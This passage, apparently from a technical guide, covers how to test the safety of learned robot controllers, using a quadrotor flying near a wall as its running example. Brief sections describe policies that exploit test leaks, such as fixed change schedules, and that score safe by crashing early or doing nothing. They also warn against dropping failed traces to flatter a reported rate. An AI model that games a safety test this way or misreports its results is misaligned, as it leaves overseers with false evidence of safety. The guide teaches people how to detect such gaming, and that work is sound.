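For the range sensor, the tester can clamp the drone at a known distance from the wall and record the sensor's readings. The scatter within a recording is the noise, and the difference between its average and the true distance is the bias. The tester needs to repeat this with several sensors and wall surfaces, because a single recording gives only one value of the bias.

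The test should include the measured strength and at least one stronger level. Chen and colleagues did this for a policy that controls two robot arms from camera images. They took the command delay (83 ms) and command noise (0.020 radians) from logs of the real robot and placed both at the second of four levels, so the test covered conditions milder and harsher than the hardware's. At the harshest level, the policy kept 95% of its normal performance when gravity changed but only 33% when the camera images were blurred. Without a measured level for comparison, nobody could tell whether that much blur is plausible.

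Many published ranges have no such basis. *RRLS*, the Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024), takes its ranges from earlier papers on learning algorithms. The torso mass of Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, ranges from 0.1 to 3.0, with a normal value of 0.33. This is fine for comparing algorithms, but it doesn't describe how real robots differ from one another. Disturbances can also be too weak. *Onboard Wind Estimation for Small UAVs Equipped with Low-Cost Sensors* (2026) adds Dryden turbulence of at most 1 m/s to a steady wind. Testing a controller only with that would show little of how the example's 1.5 m/s gusts can affect it.

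### Disturbances with a common cause

In the quadrotor claim, the gusts have a standard deviation of 1 N whatever the average wind. This is crude, because strong winds usually bring strong gusts. A better test draws the average wind speed $V$ first and computes the gust parameters and forces from it. For the quadrotor, the gust speed could have a standard deviation of $0.15\,V$ and a time constant of $15/V$ seconds, with $V$ in m/s, and the drag law would convert wind speed to force.

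| Average wind | Gust standard deviation | Time constant | Average force | Force standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 0.75 m/s | 3.0 s | 0.8 N | 0.2 N |
| 10 m/s | 1.5 m/s | 1.5 s | 3.1 N | 0.9 N |

The original 1 N is about right for an average wind of 10 m/s. At 5 m/s, producing that force would take gusts of 3.3 m/s, two-thirds of the average wind. If a test draws every disturbance independently, many of its episodes will contain such unlikely combinations, and too few will contain likely ones. Cold weather, for example, reduces the drone's thrust by weakening the battery, and it also makes the air denser, so the same wind pushes harder. If the logs contain all of these quantities, the simplest method is to replay whole stretches of them together, which preserves their correlations without having to model them.

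Setting each parameter's range independently can produce unrealistic combinations. In *RRLS*, Ant's two front legs can each have a mass between 0.01 and 3.0, so one can be 300 times as heavy as the other. A low score on such a robot is weak evidence about a real machine. The Dryden model has a similar weakness. *Wind Estimation Using Quadcopter Motion* (2019) lists among the model's known limitations that it ignores the links between fluctuations in different directions.

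Some tests vary factors together even though they have no physical connection. In one Robust-Gymnasium task, Gu and colleagues vary a door's distance from the robot together with the height of its handle. The task is meant to check whether a policy has come to rely on a coincidence, not to imitate real conditions such as weather.

### Could any controller pass?

A test that no controller can pass doesn't distinguish a good policy from a bad one. The equations of motion showed that the quadrotor can produce at most about 11.0 N of sideways force while holding its altitude. Setting the drag from a steady wind equal to this force gives a wind speed of $v = \sqrt{2 \times 11.0/(1.225 \times 0.05)} \approx 18.9$ m/s. A stronger steady wind blows the drone into the wall whatever the controller does.

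Disturbances that the quadrotor can handle separately may be impossible to handle in combination. If a weak battery cuts thrust by 10% and the quadrotor carries an extra 0.2 kg, the sideways force it can resist falls from 11.0 N to 6.1 N, and the limiting wind falls from 18.9 to about 14 m/s. The 8 N cap in the claim would then be too high. The claim excludes payloads, but a tester who added one anyway would create impossible flights without noticing. Copying settings from another study carries the same risk. Gu and colleagues simulate Ant under a gravity of 14.715 m/s², one and a half times the Earth's. Under that gravity, the quadrotor would weigh 14.7 N, which equals its maximum thrust, so it would have no thrust left to resist wind.

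Starting states need the same check. At 3 m/s towards the wall, the drone needs at least $3^2/(2 \times 11) \approx 0.41$ m to stop in still air. If it starts 0.7 m from the wall at that speed, it stops at most 0.29 m away and breaks the 0.5 m limit whatever the controller does.

These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. In a steady wind with a force of 8 N, the drone has 3 N to spare, and stopping a drift of 2 m/s with 3 N takes 0.67 m. Whether a whole flight is survivable depends on the order of the gusts, so the tester needs a reference controller that is given the full model and disturbance trace in advance. This can be a model predictive controller, like the one with perfect foresight in PC-Gym. If it completes the flight without a violation, the trace is survivable.

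A failure of the reference controller is harder to interpret, because its optimiser may have missed a solution. Success is also limited evidence, because a controller given the future wind can lean into a gust before it arrives, which no deployed controller can do. A second reference that is given the current wind but not the future wind helps to separate traces that a skilled controller could handle from those that require advance knowledge of the wind.

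Suppose the reference controller completes 970 of 1,000 traces, and the learned policy has violations on 50, including all 30 that the reference failed. The policy therefore fails on 20 of the 970 traces known to be survivable, or 2.1%, which is the fair figure for judging the policy. But the safety claim covers all flights in the stated conditions, where the failure rate is 5%. If the 30 traces represent realistic winds, the makers should lower the permitted wind speed or fit stronger motors, because deleting the traces would improve the reported rate without making the flights safer.

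An impossible task can still be useful if the tester knows that it is impossible. Yuan and colleagues asked a simulated quadrotor to follow a path that went outside its position limits, to see whether each controller would sacrifice tracking accuracy or violate the limits. A predictive controller that learned from data stayed within the limits but tracked the path less accurately. A learned policy with a filter for unsafe commands had difficulty balancing the two requirements.

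### Keeping test disturbances out of training

Engineers train many learned controllers with domain randomization, in which the simulator draws new physical parameters, such as mass or friction, for each training episode. They hope that a policy that works on many simulated machines will also work on the real one. A test that draws from the same ranges measures interpolation, because the new values lie between ones the policy has already trained on.

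By default, *RRLS* uses the same set of parameter values for training and testing. Its domain randomization samples uniformly from the set, and its standard test lays an even grid over it. Zouitine and colleagues trained each method with ten seeds on sets with three varying parameters. TD3, a standard algorithm, trained only at the normal parameter values, while M2TD3 trained against an opponent that picks damaging values. The worst case is the lowest score on the grid.

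| Method | Ant, average | Ant, worst case | Hopper, average | Hopper, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 2,600 | −124 | 733 | 69 |
| Domain randomization | 7,501 | 20 | 1,688 | 245 |
| M2TD3 | 5,577 | 2,323 | 1,193 | 274 |

Domain randomization had the best average on all five robots, as expected, since the test average covers the distribution it trained on. But its Ant policy scored 20 at one point inside the training range. So a policy can fail even when it only has to interpolate, and an average over the range hides the failure. Finding such points in larger sets takes a deliberate search.

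A reference controller is also needed to interpret the worst-case scores. On Ant, M2TD3 scored 2,323 in its worst case, which shows that a score better than 20 was possible. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, both robust methods scored below 300, with a standard deviation across seeds of more than 130, and we can't tell from these scores whether any controller could have handled the hardest settings. The scores measure reward, not safety violations, so they are only limited evidence of whether a controller would satisfy a safety constraint.

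Testing inside the training range is reasonable when good measurements show that the range covers the conditions in the claim. The tester then needs fresh random seeds, so that the policy doesn't meet the exact traces it was trained on. Such a test can't show how the policy would behave if the measurements were wrong, which is the usual worry when moving from a simulator to hardware.

Chen and colleagues provide a clearer separation for a simulated humanoid robot, the Unitree G1.

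| Factor | Training range | Test value outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Contact friction | 0.2 to 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Mass of the robot's parts | 0.7 to 1.3 times normal | 1.5 times normal |
| Command delay | 20 to 60 ms | 80 ms |

Even there, only five of 31 test conditions are beyond the training ranges, and 18 are on the boundary. In a companion task, opening a drawer with a robot arm, 14 of 16 conditions are outside those ranges. A policy trained with domain randomization reached 99.6% task performance, but none of its episodes stayed within the safety budget for the arm's joint limits. A method that penalised uncertain safety outcomes during training matched its performance and stayed within the budget in 84% of episodes.

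A tester can also hold back a kind of disturbance instead of a range of values. For the quadrotor, the developers could train on Dryden turbulence while the tester uses recorded wind from the site. The two winds could have the same average, strength and time constant, so a drop in performance would point to something the Dryden model lacks.

### How far robustness carries over

Experiments with these suites suggest that robustness to one disturbance is a poor predictor of robustness to another. Gu and colleagues applied Gaussian noise with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.15 to the observations or actions of the running robot. PPO's performance fell quickly as the noise grew, and fell most when the noise appeared only after training. Disturbing the observations every 50 steps did more damage than doing so every 100 steps at the same strength. Their published results are mainly learning curves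 from three seeds in the single-robot tasks, so the directions of these effects are more trustworthy than their sizes. They also used uniform noise between 0.2 and 0.8, which has a mean of 0.5, so much of the damage from that setting may come from the constant offset.

Yuan and colleagues trained one policy to balance a pole on a cart while an opponent disturbed its commands. The policy coped well with noise in its commands but was less robust to changes in the pole's length. Training with random pole lengths improved robustness to those changes. On a larger scale, Chen and colleagues likewise found that the kind of disturbance a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it did best.

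Their main comparison covers 20 algorithms under 220 disturbance settings, with five training seeds each. Both robust and standard methods got worse as the disturbances grew stronger, and the robust methods' lead shrank from 10.3 points under the mildest disturbances to 5.1 under the strongest, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance. Separately, they tested their best method that learns by interacting with a simulator and their best that learns from recorded data under several disturbances at once. Both fell below half of their normal scores, further than under any single disturbance. The quadrotor claim covers wind and range error in the same flight, so the test has to inject them together, even if the policy has already passed with each one alone.

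## Making the disturbances change over time

In the Dryden model, the wind's average, gust strength and time constant stay the same for the whole flight. But real wind can pick up while the drone is halfway along a wall, and a propeller can crack mid-flight. A controller that handles both light and strong wind may still fail when the wind changes from one to the other. If the wind force on the 1 kg quadrotor jumps by 4 N and the controller takes half a second to respond, the drone moves 0.5 m towards the wall and reaches a speed of 2 m/s.

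### A model with moving parameters

Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give a general model of such changes in *NS-Gym*, which describes an open-source toolkit for nonstationary environments. They make the transition rule depend on a set of parameters that can change with time. With $\psi_t$ for the parameters at step $t$, the model is

$$s_{t+1} \sim P(\,\cdot \mid s_t, a_t, \psi_t), \qquad \psi_{t+1} = \begin{cases} u(\psi_t, t) & \text{if a change is due at step } t, \\ \psi_t & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

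where the update rule $u$ may include random draws. For the quadrotor, $\psi_t$ could contain the average wind, the gust strength, the gust time constant and the thrust that each rotor can still produce. A regime lasts for as long as $\psi_t$ stays the same, and its length is called the sojourn time.

If $\psi_t$ follows a fixed random rule, the disturbances are not truly nonstationary. The state and $\psi_t$ together form an ordinary stationary process, and the controller's only problem is that it can't see all of it. If the tester draws a new wind schedule for each flight from the same rule, the flights are still independent repeats of one experiment, and "at most 1% of flights" keeps its meaning. But if propeller wear carries over from one flight to the next, the flights are no longer independent. To get independent repeats, the tester then has to simulate the propeller's whole life, from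 new to replacement, repeatedly.

Keplinger and colleagues sort nonstationary problems by four questions, which a tester can answer for the quadrotor as follows.

1. What changes? The average wind and the gusts change, while the drone's mass stays the same.
2. How does it change? The wind switches between a few regimes at random moments.
3. Can the controller detect the change? It receives no signal, but it may infer a change from its own drift.
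4. Does it know the new value? It doesn't, unless the real drone will carry a wind sensor.

The last two questions are separate because an alarm can signal that something is wrong without identifying what. In practice, a monitor would supply the alarm and another program would update the controller's model, and both steps take time. If the real drone's monitor takes 1.5 s to detect a change, a simulator that signals changes immediately gives the controller 1.5 s of warning that it won't have outdoors.

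### How NS-Gym builds a changing environment

NS-Gym wraps existing simulated tasks, including simple control problems, grid worlds and walking robots. It has no quadrotor, but a tester can copy its design into another simulator. An experiment has these steps:

1. The tester chooses a task and the parameters to vary, such as the mass of a pole that a cart must balance.
2. A scheduler decides when each parameter changes. At every time step it returns true or false, and it can fire continuously, periodically, at chosen steps or at random.
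3. An update function decides how the parameter changes, for example by a fixed increment or a bounded random walk.
4. The tester sets the notification level. The controller can get no notification, a flag that a named parameter has changed, or the flag together with the size of the change.
5. The controller acts in the changing environment. If it plans ahead, it does so in a stationary copy, which contains the current parameters only if the tester has allowed detailed notification.

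Because the scheduler and the update function are separate, a tester can vary the timing of the changes without altering the changes themselves, or vary the changes and keep the timing. The planner gets a stationary copy of the simulator because, with a full copy, it could run the schedule forward and see the changes before they happened.

### What notification was worth

Keplinger and colleagues tested six algorithms, five of them both with and without notification. "Notified" means that the algorithm also had access to the current model. The table gives results for four of the algorithms on the pole-balancing task, where the score is the number of steps before the pole falls, up to 2,500. In one experiment the pole's mass jumped from 0.1 to 1.5, and in the other it grew by 0.1 at every step.

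| Algorithm | Jump, not notified | Jump, notified | Steady growth, not notified | Steady growth, notified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 641 | 679 | 149 | 703 |
| Tree search mixed with an old policy | 467 | 703 | 109 | 1,392 |
| AlphaZero | 273 | 902 | 251 | 204 |
| Double deep Q-learning | 139 | 231 | 96 | 101 |

Tree search plans by simulating many possible futures. AlphaZero guides this kind of search with trained neural networks, while double deep Q-learning uses a trained network to choose actions without searching. In the row for the mixed method, the old policy has a weight of 0.25.

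Under steady growth, notification improved the performance of pure tree search by a factor of almost five and that of the mixed method by a factor of nearly thirteen. This is plausible, since a planner with an outdated model plans for the pole as it was before it changed. The network without search gained little, with only 0.4 seconds to collect data and retrain.

The paper concludes that notification generally helps, but its results include clear exceptions. AlphaZero did worse with notification under steady growth, and when the mass jumped to 1.0 instead of 1.5, notification lowered its score from 441 to 231. On Frozen Lake, a grid world with slippery ice, a planner that assumes the worst case reached the goal in 71% of episodes under continuous change, with or without notification. A cautious controller may therefore need less information about exactly what changed.

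These figures are weak evidence about safety, and the scores should not be read as predictions about any real machine. In the experiments with a single change, the change always came right after the first step. The algorithm then spent nearly the whole episode under one set of dynamics, so the experiments mainly tested how it performs with a wrong model and revealed little about how it handles a change mid-run. The steady growth is also extreme, since the pole is about a hundred times as heavy after 100 steps as at the start.

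### Different shapes of change

*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) surveys policies that adapt from recent experience without retraining. It distinguishes abrupt changes, gradual drift, recurring conditions and one-way degradation. A safety tester should distinguish them too, since each can expose a different weakness.

| Change | Quadrotor example | What it tests |
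|---|---|---|
| Jump | The drone leaves the shelter of a building | Whether it stays safe before it has adjusted |
| Drift | The battery slowly loses voltage | Whether it notices a change made of tiny steps |
| Cycle | Wind rises and falls as the drone passes a row of gaps | Whether its corrections arrive too late |
| Wear | A propeller loses thrust and never regains it | How much wear uses up the safety margin |
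| Fault with repair | A blocked sensor clears | Whether it stops compensating afterwards |
| Recurring regimes | Strong wind returns after a calm spell | Whether it can still handle an earlier condition |

To compare different shapes of change over time fairly, the tester should keep the size of the change the same. *Tracking Drift* (2026) does this for simulated robots. It scales body mass by factors between 0.7 and 1.3 and joint friction by factors between 0.5 and 1.5, applying the changes as jumps, linear drift or a sine wave with the same limits. Differences in scores then mostly reflect the shape.

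Faults that are later repaired need to be tested both when they start and when they end. Suppose a sensor reads 10 cm too short, so the drone seems closer to the wall than it is, and an adaptive controller learns to add 10 cm to every reading. If the sensor recovers, the controller will overestimate its distance to the wall by 10 cm until it unlearns the correction, which makes the repair more dangerous than the fault. Experiments by Coursey and colleagues also include a fault with repair, in which a running robot loses and regains a leg.

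Wear can also differ between parts of one machine. *Space-sampled Value Decay* (Störck, Hartmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of factory transport systems with many independent carts, whose bearings wear at different rates because some carts are used more heavily than others. For the quadrotor, weakening all four rotors equally would miss the harder case in which one weak rotor tips the drone sideways.

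Earlier software offers some of these shapes, but often changes the disturbance only between episodes. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020) provides random walks, one-way drift that stops at a limit, and drift that returns to its starting value at the limit, as wear does when someone replaces the part. It updates the parameter after a set number of episodes. This suits slow wear, but it cannot simulate a gust front that hits a drone mid-flight, when the drone is already close to the wall.

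Slow drift needs its own test if the controller's behavior depends on past conditions. For a frozen policy that reacts only to the current observation, a slow drift is roughly a series of stationary tests, so a sweep over fixed parameter values covers it. A recurrent policy, which has an internal memory, or a classical controller that accumulates past errors can behave differently at the same parameter value depending on what came before.

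### Why the waiting times should be random

If the wind strengthens exactly 30 seconds into every training flight, a policy can learn to back away from the wall at second 28. It will do well in a test with the same schedule but may hit the wall when the wind strengthens at second 20.

Removing the clock from the observations doesn't prevent this. *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents* (Deverett, Faulkner et al., 2019) shows that agents can learn to keep time without one. The agents saw two flashes between 0.17 and 1.67 seconds apart and then had to wait equally long before responding. A recurrent agent became almost perfect, and its internal activity rose during the first interval and fell back during the second, like a counter. An agent without memory also learned the task, though more slowly and less accurately. It moved its gaze along a fixed path and used its position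 on the path to track time. A quadrotor that always scans the wall from left to right at the same speed can use its position in the scan the same way.

Pednekar, Garrido-Pérez and colleagues (2026) found in *Chronocooked*, a simulated kitchen with a hidden oven timer, that recurrent agents with enough memory could learn fixed intervals without any time signal or explicit reward for good timing. Agents without memory had only limited success. Both studies show that a flight policy could learn a wind schedule, but they don't show how often one would, because their tasks were built around timing.

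Fixed schedules are common nonetheless. *Factored Adaptation for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2022) includes a running robot subject to a wind force of $10 + 10\sin(0.005\,t)$, which repeats every 1,257 steps. Chen and colleagues push a robot's torso with 60 N for 12 steps out of every 250, in a random direction but at regular times. The regular timing probably does little harm in their test, because they freeze each policy before exposing it to the pushes. Using this schedule for both training and testing would be a poor choice.

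The simplest remedy is to draw the time between changes from an exponential distribution. With an average of 20 seconds, the chance of a change in the next second is about 5% however long the current regime has lasted, so counting seconds gives the policy no information. Some real changes do follow patterns in time. An old bearing is more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one, and demand on a power grid follows the time of day. A controller may use such patterns in the test if they will also exist in deployment.

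### A wind schedule for the quadrotor

The example schedule below has three regimes for training and testing and a fourth, "squally", that the tester withholds from the developers. Squally wind has the same average as breezy wind, but its gusts are twice as strong. A policy that has learned to infer gust strength from the average wind will underestimate the squally gusts.

```
regime     average    gust s.d.    time constant
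calm        3 m/s     0.45 m/s     5.0 s
breezy      8 m/s     1.2 m/s      1.9 s
strong     12 m/s     1.8 m/s      1.25 s
squally     8 m/s     2.4 m/s      1.9 s     (test only)

make_trace(seed, allowed):
    rng    = new random generator(seed)
    regime = rng.pick(allowed)
    wait   = rng.exponential(mean = 20 s)
    V      = regime.average
    gust   = regime.sd * rng.normal()
    repeat for 3,000 steps of 0.02 s:
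        if wait <= 0:
            regime = rng.pick(allowed, except regime)
            wait   = rng.exponential(mean = 20 s)
            write step and regime to the tester's log
        V    = V + 0.02 * (regime.average - V)
        a    = exp(-0.02 / regime.time_constant)
        gust = a * gust + regime.sd * sqrt(1 - a^2) * rng.normal()
        v    = V + gust
        save min(8 N, 0.0306 * v * |v|) as the wind force
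        wait = wait - 0.02
```

The factor 0.0306 comes from the drag law. The calm, breezy and strong averages correspond to forces of about 0.3, 2.0 and 4.4 N. After a switch, the average wind moves towards its new value with a time constant of one second, so it doesn't jump within a single step. Switches happen three times per minute on average, but about 5% of flights have none, which shows how the controller performs without them.

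The wind has its own random number generator, as does each disturbance in the library by Chen and colleagues. If the wind and the sensor noise shared a generator, adding a second sensor would change the wind, and two controllers with different sensors would no longer be tested on the same wind trace.

This schedule replaces the wind distribution in the quadrotor's safety claim, so the claim must state the regimes and their average duration. The tester should run one set of flights with the three known regimes to check the claim and a separate set with all four, because a combined violation rate would describe neither set. In the second set, half of the changes lead into or out of squally wind.

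### How the rate of change sets the score

Suppose a policy is too close to the wall for 2 seconds after every change and safe at all other times. If changes come $r$ times per second and each causes $d$ seconds of violation, the share of time in violation is

$$r \times d,$$

as long as the unsafe periods don't overlap. With three changes a minute, this gives $3 \times 2/60 = 10\%$. With one change every ten minutes, it gives $2/600 \approx 0.33\%$. The policy is identical in both tests, so the thirtyfold difference comes entirely from the schedule.

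The share of flights with a violation also depends on the schedule. If waiting times are exponential, then at the faster rate 95% of one-minute flights contain at least one change, compared with about 9.5% at the slower rate.

The rate of change can determine which of two controllers looks safer. For example, this policy could be compared with one that ignores changes but drifts too close to the wall 1% of the time, whatever the wind does. The second policy looks ten times as safe at three changes a minute, equally safe at one change every 200 seconds, and three times as dangerous at one change every ten minutes. Run and Ding also note that two agents can earn a similar average reward even though one recovers immediately after a change and the other fails badly but does well in between. They recommend deliberately varying how often changes occur.

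A tester should therefore report violations per change as well as per unit of time. In this example, both schedules produce 2 seconds of violation per change, and a reader can multiply that figure by how often the wind changes at a particular site to estimate the violation time there. The tester should also break the result down by type of change. If a switch from calm to strong wind causes 4 seconds of violation and the reverse causes none, an average of 2 seconds applies only where both are equally common. Measures of recovery after a change and of the loss of earlier skills belong with the other safety measures.

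Reporting violations per change also saves computing time, because the tester can simulate changes more often than they really occur. At three changes a minute, 1,000 one-minute flights contain about 3,000 changes, which would take about 30,000 flights at one change every ten minutes. Simulating more frequent changes works only if the controller settles before the next change. To check this, the tester can compare violations per change for changes that followed a long quiet spell and changes that came soon after another. If the two figures differ, violations per change depend on how often changes occur, and the tester needs runs at the real rate.

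With random schedules, the number of changes also varies between runs. In one task that Störck and colleagues built, the correct landing pad switches with a probability of 0.000008 per step, or eight times in a million steps on average. The standard deviation is almost three, so one run may easily have twice as many switches as another. They published the exact switch times for every run, which lets others calculate results per change.

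### Leaks that make adaptation look easier

A leak is information in the test that the controller won't have in use. The most direct kind reveals when changes happen. NS-Gym's observations include, by design, the number of steps since the episode began. This is harmless if the waiting times between changes are memoryless, but it reveals the timing of changes on a fixed schedule. The tester can check for this leak by shifting all changes by a random amount and running the policy again. If violations rise sharply although the winds are the same, the policy had probably learned the timing.

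A policy can also identify the regime from the simulator's state. In the wind schedule above, calm wind always averages 3 m/s, so a policy with a good wind estimate could learn one response for each of the three training averages. Drawing the calm average from 2 to 4 m/s each time makes this harder. A policy can also identify the regime from the starting position if every strong-wind flight starts at the same corner of the building.

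A controller that keeps learning may also detect a change from its reward. In the landing task by Störck and colleagues, the observation doesn't show which pad is correct, but the reward depends on the distance to the correct pad, so the learner finds out soon after a switch. They avoided this in a second task, where the agent must pick up one of two boxes and the reward reveals a switch only after the agent has chosen. A real drone may have no equivalent of the simulator's reward, which is often calculated from the exact distance to the wall.

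Resets can hide the effects of a change. Many simulators restore every parameter at the start of an episode, so a propeller that cracked in one episode is intact in the next. Störck and colleagues let changes persist across resets, as they would on a real machine. Resets also return the drone to a safe distance and usually clear a recurrent policy's memory, so a policy that never recovers from a change can still start every flight in good condition.

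The end of an episode has a similar effect. If the wind changes one second before the time limit, the test records at most one second of a two-second violation. If a crash ends the flight at the first change, the policy never encounters the later ones. The tester can let flights run for a few seconds after the last change, and should publish how many changes each controller encountered. Otherwise, a policy that crashes at the first of three changes, with one logged violation, looks safer than a policy that survives all three but comes slightly too close each time, with three.

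## Measuring safety and robustness

The earlier wall example showed that an average cost can hide a crash. Other measures can distinguish two new hypothetical quadrotor controllers that both average 10 violating steps per flight, well within the budget of 25. Over 100 one-minute flights, controller A strays 2 cm past the 0.5 m limit for 10 steps in every flight. Controller B respects the limit in 99 flights but spends 1,000 steps, or 20 seconds, in contact with the wall in the other.

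### Seven measures for two controllers

Let $x_{i,t}$ be the drone's distance from the wall at step $t$ of flight $i$, and let $e_{i,t} = \max(0,\ 0.5 - x_{i,t})$ be the excess, or how far the drone is past the limit. $N_i$ is the number of violating steps in flight $i$, $n$ is the number of flights, and $\Delta t$ is the 20 ms step. $T_i$ is the time until the first violation, or until the end of the flight if there is none, and $K$ is the number of flights with a violation. The example treats the drone as a point, so contact with the wall is 50 cm past the limit. A first crosses the limit 30 seconds into each flight, and B crosses it 10 seconds into its one flight with a violation.

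| Measure | Formula | A | B | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cumulative cost | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i N_i$ | 10 | 10 | How the cost is spread over flights, and how deep the violations are |
| Share of safe episodes | Share of flights with $N_i = 0$ | 0% | 99% | Whether a violation is a slight drift or a crash |
| Largest violation | $\max_{i,t} e_{i,t}$ | 2 cm | 50 cm | How often violations happen and how long they last |
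| Total excess per flight | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \sum_t e_{i,t}\,\Delta t$ | 0.4 cm·s | 10 cm·s | Whether it comes from one deep violation or many shallow ones |
| Time to first violation | $\frac{1}{K}\sum_i T_i$ | 30 s | 5,950 s | Everything after the first violation |
| Average of the worst 5% | Mean $N_i$ over the 5 costliest flights | 10 | 200 | The other 95%, and differences within the worst 5% |
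| Signed margin | $\min_t\,(x_{i,t} - 0.5)$ for each flight | −2 cm in all | −50 cm in one | How long the worst moment lasts |

Most of B's flights end without a violation. If the tester averaged the time to first violation only over flights that had one, A would score 30 seconds and B 10 seconds, and A would look safer. The formula in the table also counts the time that B flew safely.

Conditional value-at-risk, the average of the worst few per cent of episodes, depends heavily on the chosen percentage. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) reports it for the worst half. Over that half, B would score $1{,}000/50 = 20$, within the budget of 25, but over the worst 1% it would score 1,000.

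The signed margin comes from signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements on signals that change over time. If $x_t$ is the distance in metres at time $t$, "always at least 0.5 m away" becomes the minimum of $x_t - 0.5$ over the flight. "At some point" becomes a maximum, and "and" becomes the minimum of the margins of its parts. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) uses a quantity of this form to judge escape manoeuvres. It combines the smallest margin along the manoeuvre with the margin at its end, so it is negative if the vehicle leaves the safe region on the way or fails to reach a region from which it can stay safe.

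Unlike the other measures in the table, the signed margin also distinguishes between safe flights. A flight that clears the limit by 1 cm scores lower than one that clears it by 40 cm. But averaging the margin over flights is a mistake, because the average can hide a crash. If B's 99 safe flights each had a margin of 10 cm, its average margin would still be 9.4 cm despite the crash. To combine a distance with a tilt angle, the tester must also choose a common scale, and that choice can determine which limit sets the score.

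These disagreements also occur in published results. Yun and colleagues simulated a lane-keeping task in which a vehicle had to stay within 1.8 m of the centre line. They trained each method with 10 seeds and tested each seed for 1,000 episodes. Constrained policy optimization, which is designed to meet the cost limit at every update, kept 64.2% of episodes safe, while a method that adjusts a penalty on cost during training kept 30.0% safe. Yet the worst violation was 77 m for constrained policy optimization and about 1 m for the penalty method. In a second task, a quadrotor had to stay below a 3 m ceiling. Three methods kept 47.3%, 58.6% and 70.0% of episodes safe, with worst violations of 0.62, 1.79 and 2.41 m respectively, so the two measures gave opposite rankings.

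The largest violation can come from a single bad training run. It also tends to grow with the number of episodes, so it is only comparable between controllers tested over the same number of episodes.

Several papers report a second safety measure alongside an average. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) reports the number of dangerous episodes out of 100 as well as the share of dangerous actions. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives both the maximum and the expected cumulative cost, and notes that a method much safer than the methods it was compared with still violated the constraint in some episodes.

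Eckel and colleagues propose measuring the longest unbroken run of violating steps as a share of the episode's length. They argue that one long violation does more harm than several brief ones. The measure suits overheating, and it separates A from B in this example, with A scoring 0.3% and B 33%. But it would give the same score to 10 steps at 2 cm past the limit and 10 steps against the wall.

Which controller is better depends on the purpose of the 0.5 m limit. If it is a buffer against sensor error, A's 2 cm violations matter little, and its makers can probably fix them by making it aim a few centimetres further out. B's crash is more worrying because its cause is unknown. A clearly fails the quadrotor claim. B's observed rate of 1% is right at the claim's limit, and a confidence interval would show that 100 flights are far too few to confirm that B meets it.

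### How much damage a violation does

A 1 kg drone that touches the wall at 0.1 m/s has a kinetic energy of 0.005 J, and one that hits it at 2 m/s has 2 J, or 400 times as much. Both are 50 cm past the limit, so measuring the violation by distance gives the same result for both. The simulator needs a model of damage to distinguish them.

Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OOPSIEVERSE*, add such a model to two simulators of household robots. Every object and the robot itself start with a health of 100. For mechanical damage, the simulator does the following at each physics step:

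1. It splits each contact force on a part into a component along the part's acceleration and a component at right angles to it. Adding up the sizes of these components over all contacts gives $F_\parallel$, which is large in impacts, and $F_\perp$, which captures squeezing and other sustained loads.
2. It combines the two into a load, $\alpha F_\parallel + \beta F_\perp$. The weights reflect the material, since a paper cup survives a drop better than a squeeze.
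3. It compares the load with the threshold $E$ that the part can bear and computes the damage as

$$d = \Lambda \max(\alpha F_\parallel + \beta F_\perp - E,\ 0),$$

where $\Lambda$ is high for brittle materials.

4. It subtracts the damage from the part's health. An object is only as healthy as its worst part.

The formula resembles the total excess, but uses force instead of distance and has a threshold for each material. The same method applies to heat and liquids, with a safe temperature range or a tolerated amount of liquid in place of $E$.

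Balaji and colleagues used the model to test GR00T, NVIDIA's general-purpose model for controlling robots from images and instructions. The table shows four of their eight tasks.

| Task | Completed | Completed without damage | Average health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open microwave door | 92% | 4% | 34 |
| Open single door | 92% | 32% | 51 |
| Ignite wood | 60% | 0% | 8 |
| Move item from counter to microwave | 20% | 20% | 29 |

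GR00T's door opening would look excellent if only completion were measured. In the last row, every successful attempt was free of damage, yet average health was only 29. The damage must have occurred in the failed attempts, which the share of safe completions leaves out. The percentages are rough, since the paper gives 30 episodes per task but all its percentages are multiples of four, which would fit 25 episodes.

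The damage signal also seems to be useful on hardware. Balaji and colleagues trained one policy on all the demonstrations that people had recorded without seeing the health scores, and another on demonstrations with the damaging episodes removed. On a real robot arm, the first policy behaved unsafely in 75% of 20 trials and the second in 15%, with about the same completion rate. But they judged safety by looking for spills, breakage and unsafe contact, so the results don't validate the health scores. Users set the thresholds and damage rates by hand for each object, and a health of 50 doesn't correspond to any measured amount of breakage. The score is better for comparing policies on the same objects than for predicting repair costs.

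### Scores that look safe but aren't

The earlier policy that flew straight into the wall had a cost of only about 12.5 because the simulator stopped at contact. A simple fix is to apply the crash penalty at every remaining step of the flight, which raises that policy's cost to nearly 3,000. The tester should also report the share of flights that ended early.

In CRAX's walking task with hazards on the path, Tomilin and colleagues add a cost for falling. Their cost formula for the speed-limit task doesn't include one, so a humanoid that falls stops accumulating cost, although it also stops earning reward. Eckel and colleagues' measure limits this problem by dividing by the episode's length. If the crashing drone flies for one second, its 12 violating steps are about a quarter of the episode.

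A controller can also be safe because it does almost nothing. In Yun and colleagues' lane-keeping task, the vehicle should follow a path that swings 2.5 m to each side of the centre line. One method was safe in every episode but had a typical tracking error of 1.75 m, about the same as the $2.5/\sqrt{2} \approx 1.77$ m error of a vehicle that drives straight ahead. Their own method was equally safe with an error of 0.53 m, close to the minimum of roughly 0.35 m that safe driving allows, since the path leaves the permitted lane. Any results table should therefore include the score of a controller that does nothing.

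It also helps to test a controller that ignores safety. On two of the easiest CRAX tasks, even PPO trained without regard for cost ended up within the budget, so meeting the budget on those tasks is no evidence that a safety method works.

Checking the limit too rarely can hide violations. If the drone crosses the limit just after one check and returns just before the next, with constant acceleration $a$ away from the wall, the deepest point it can reach is

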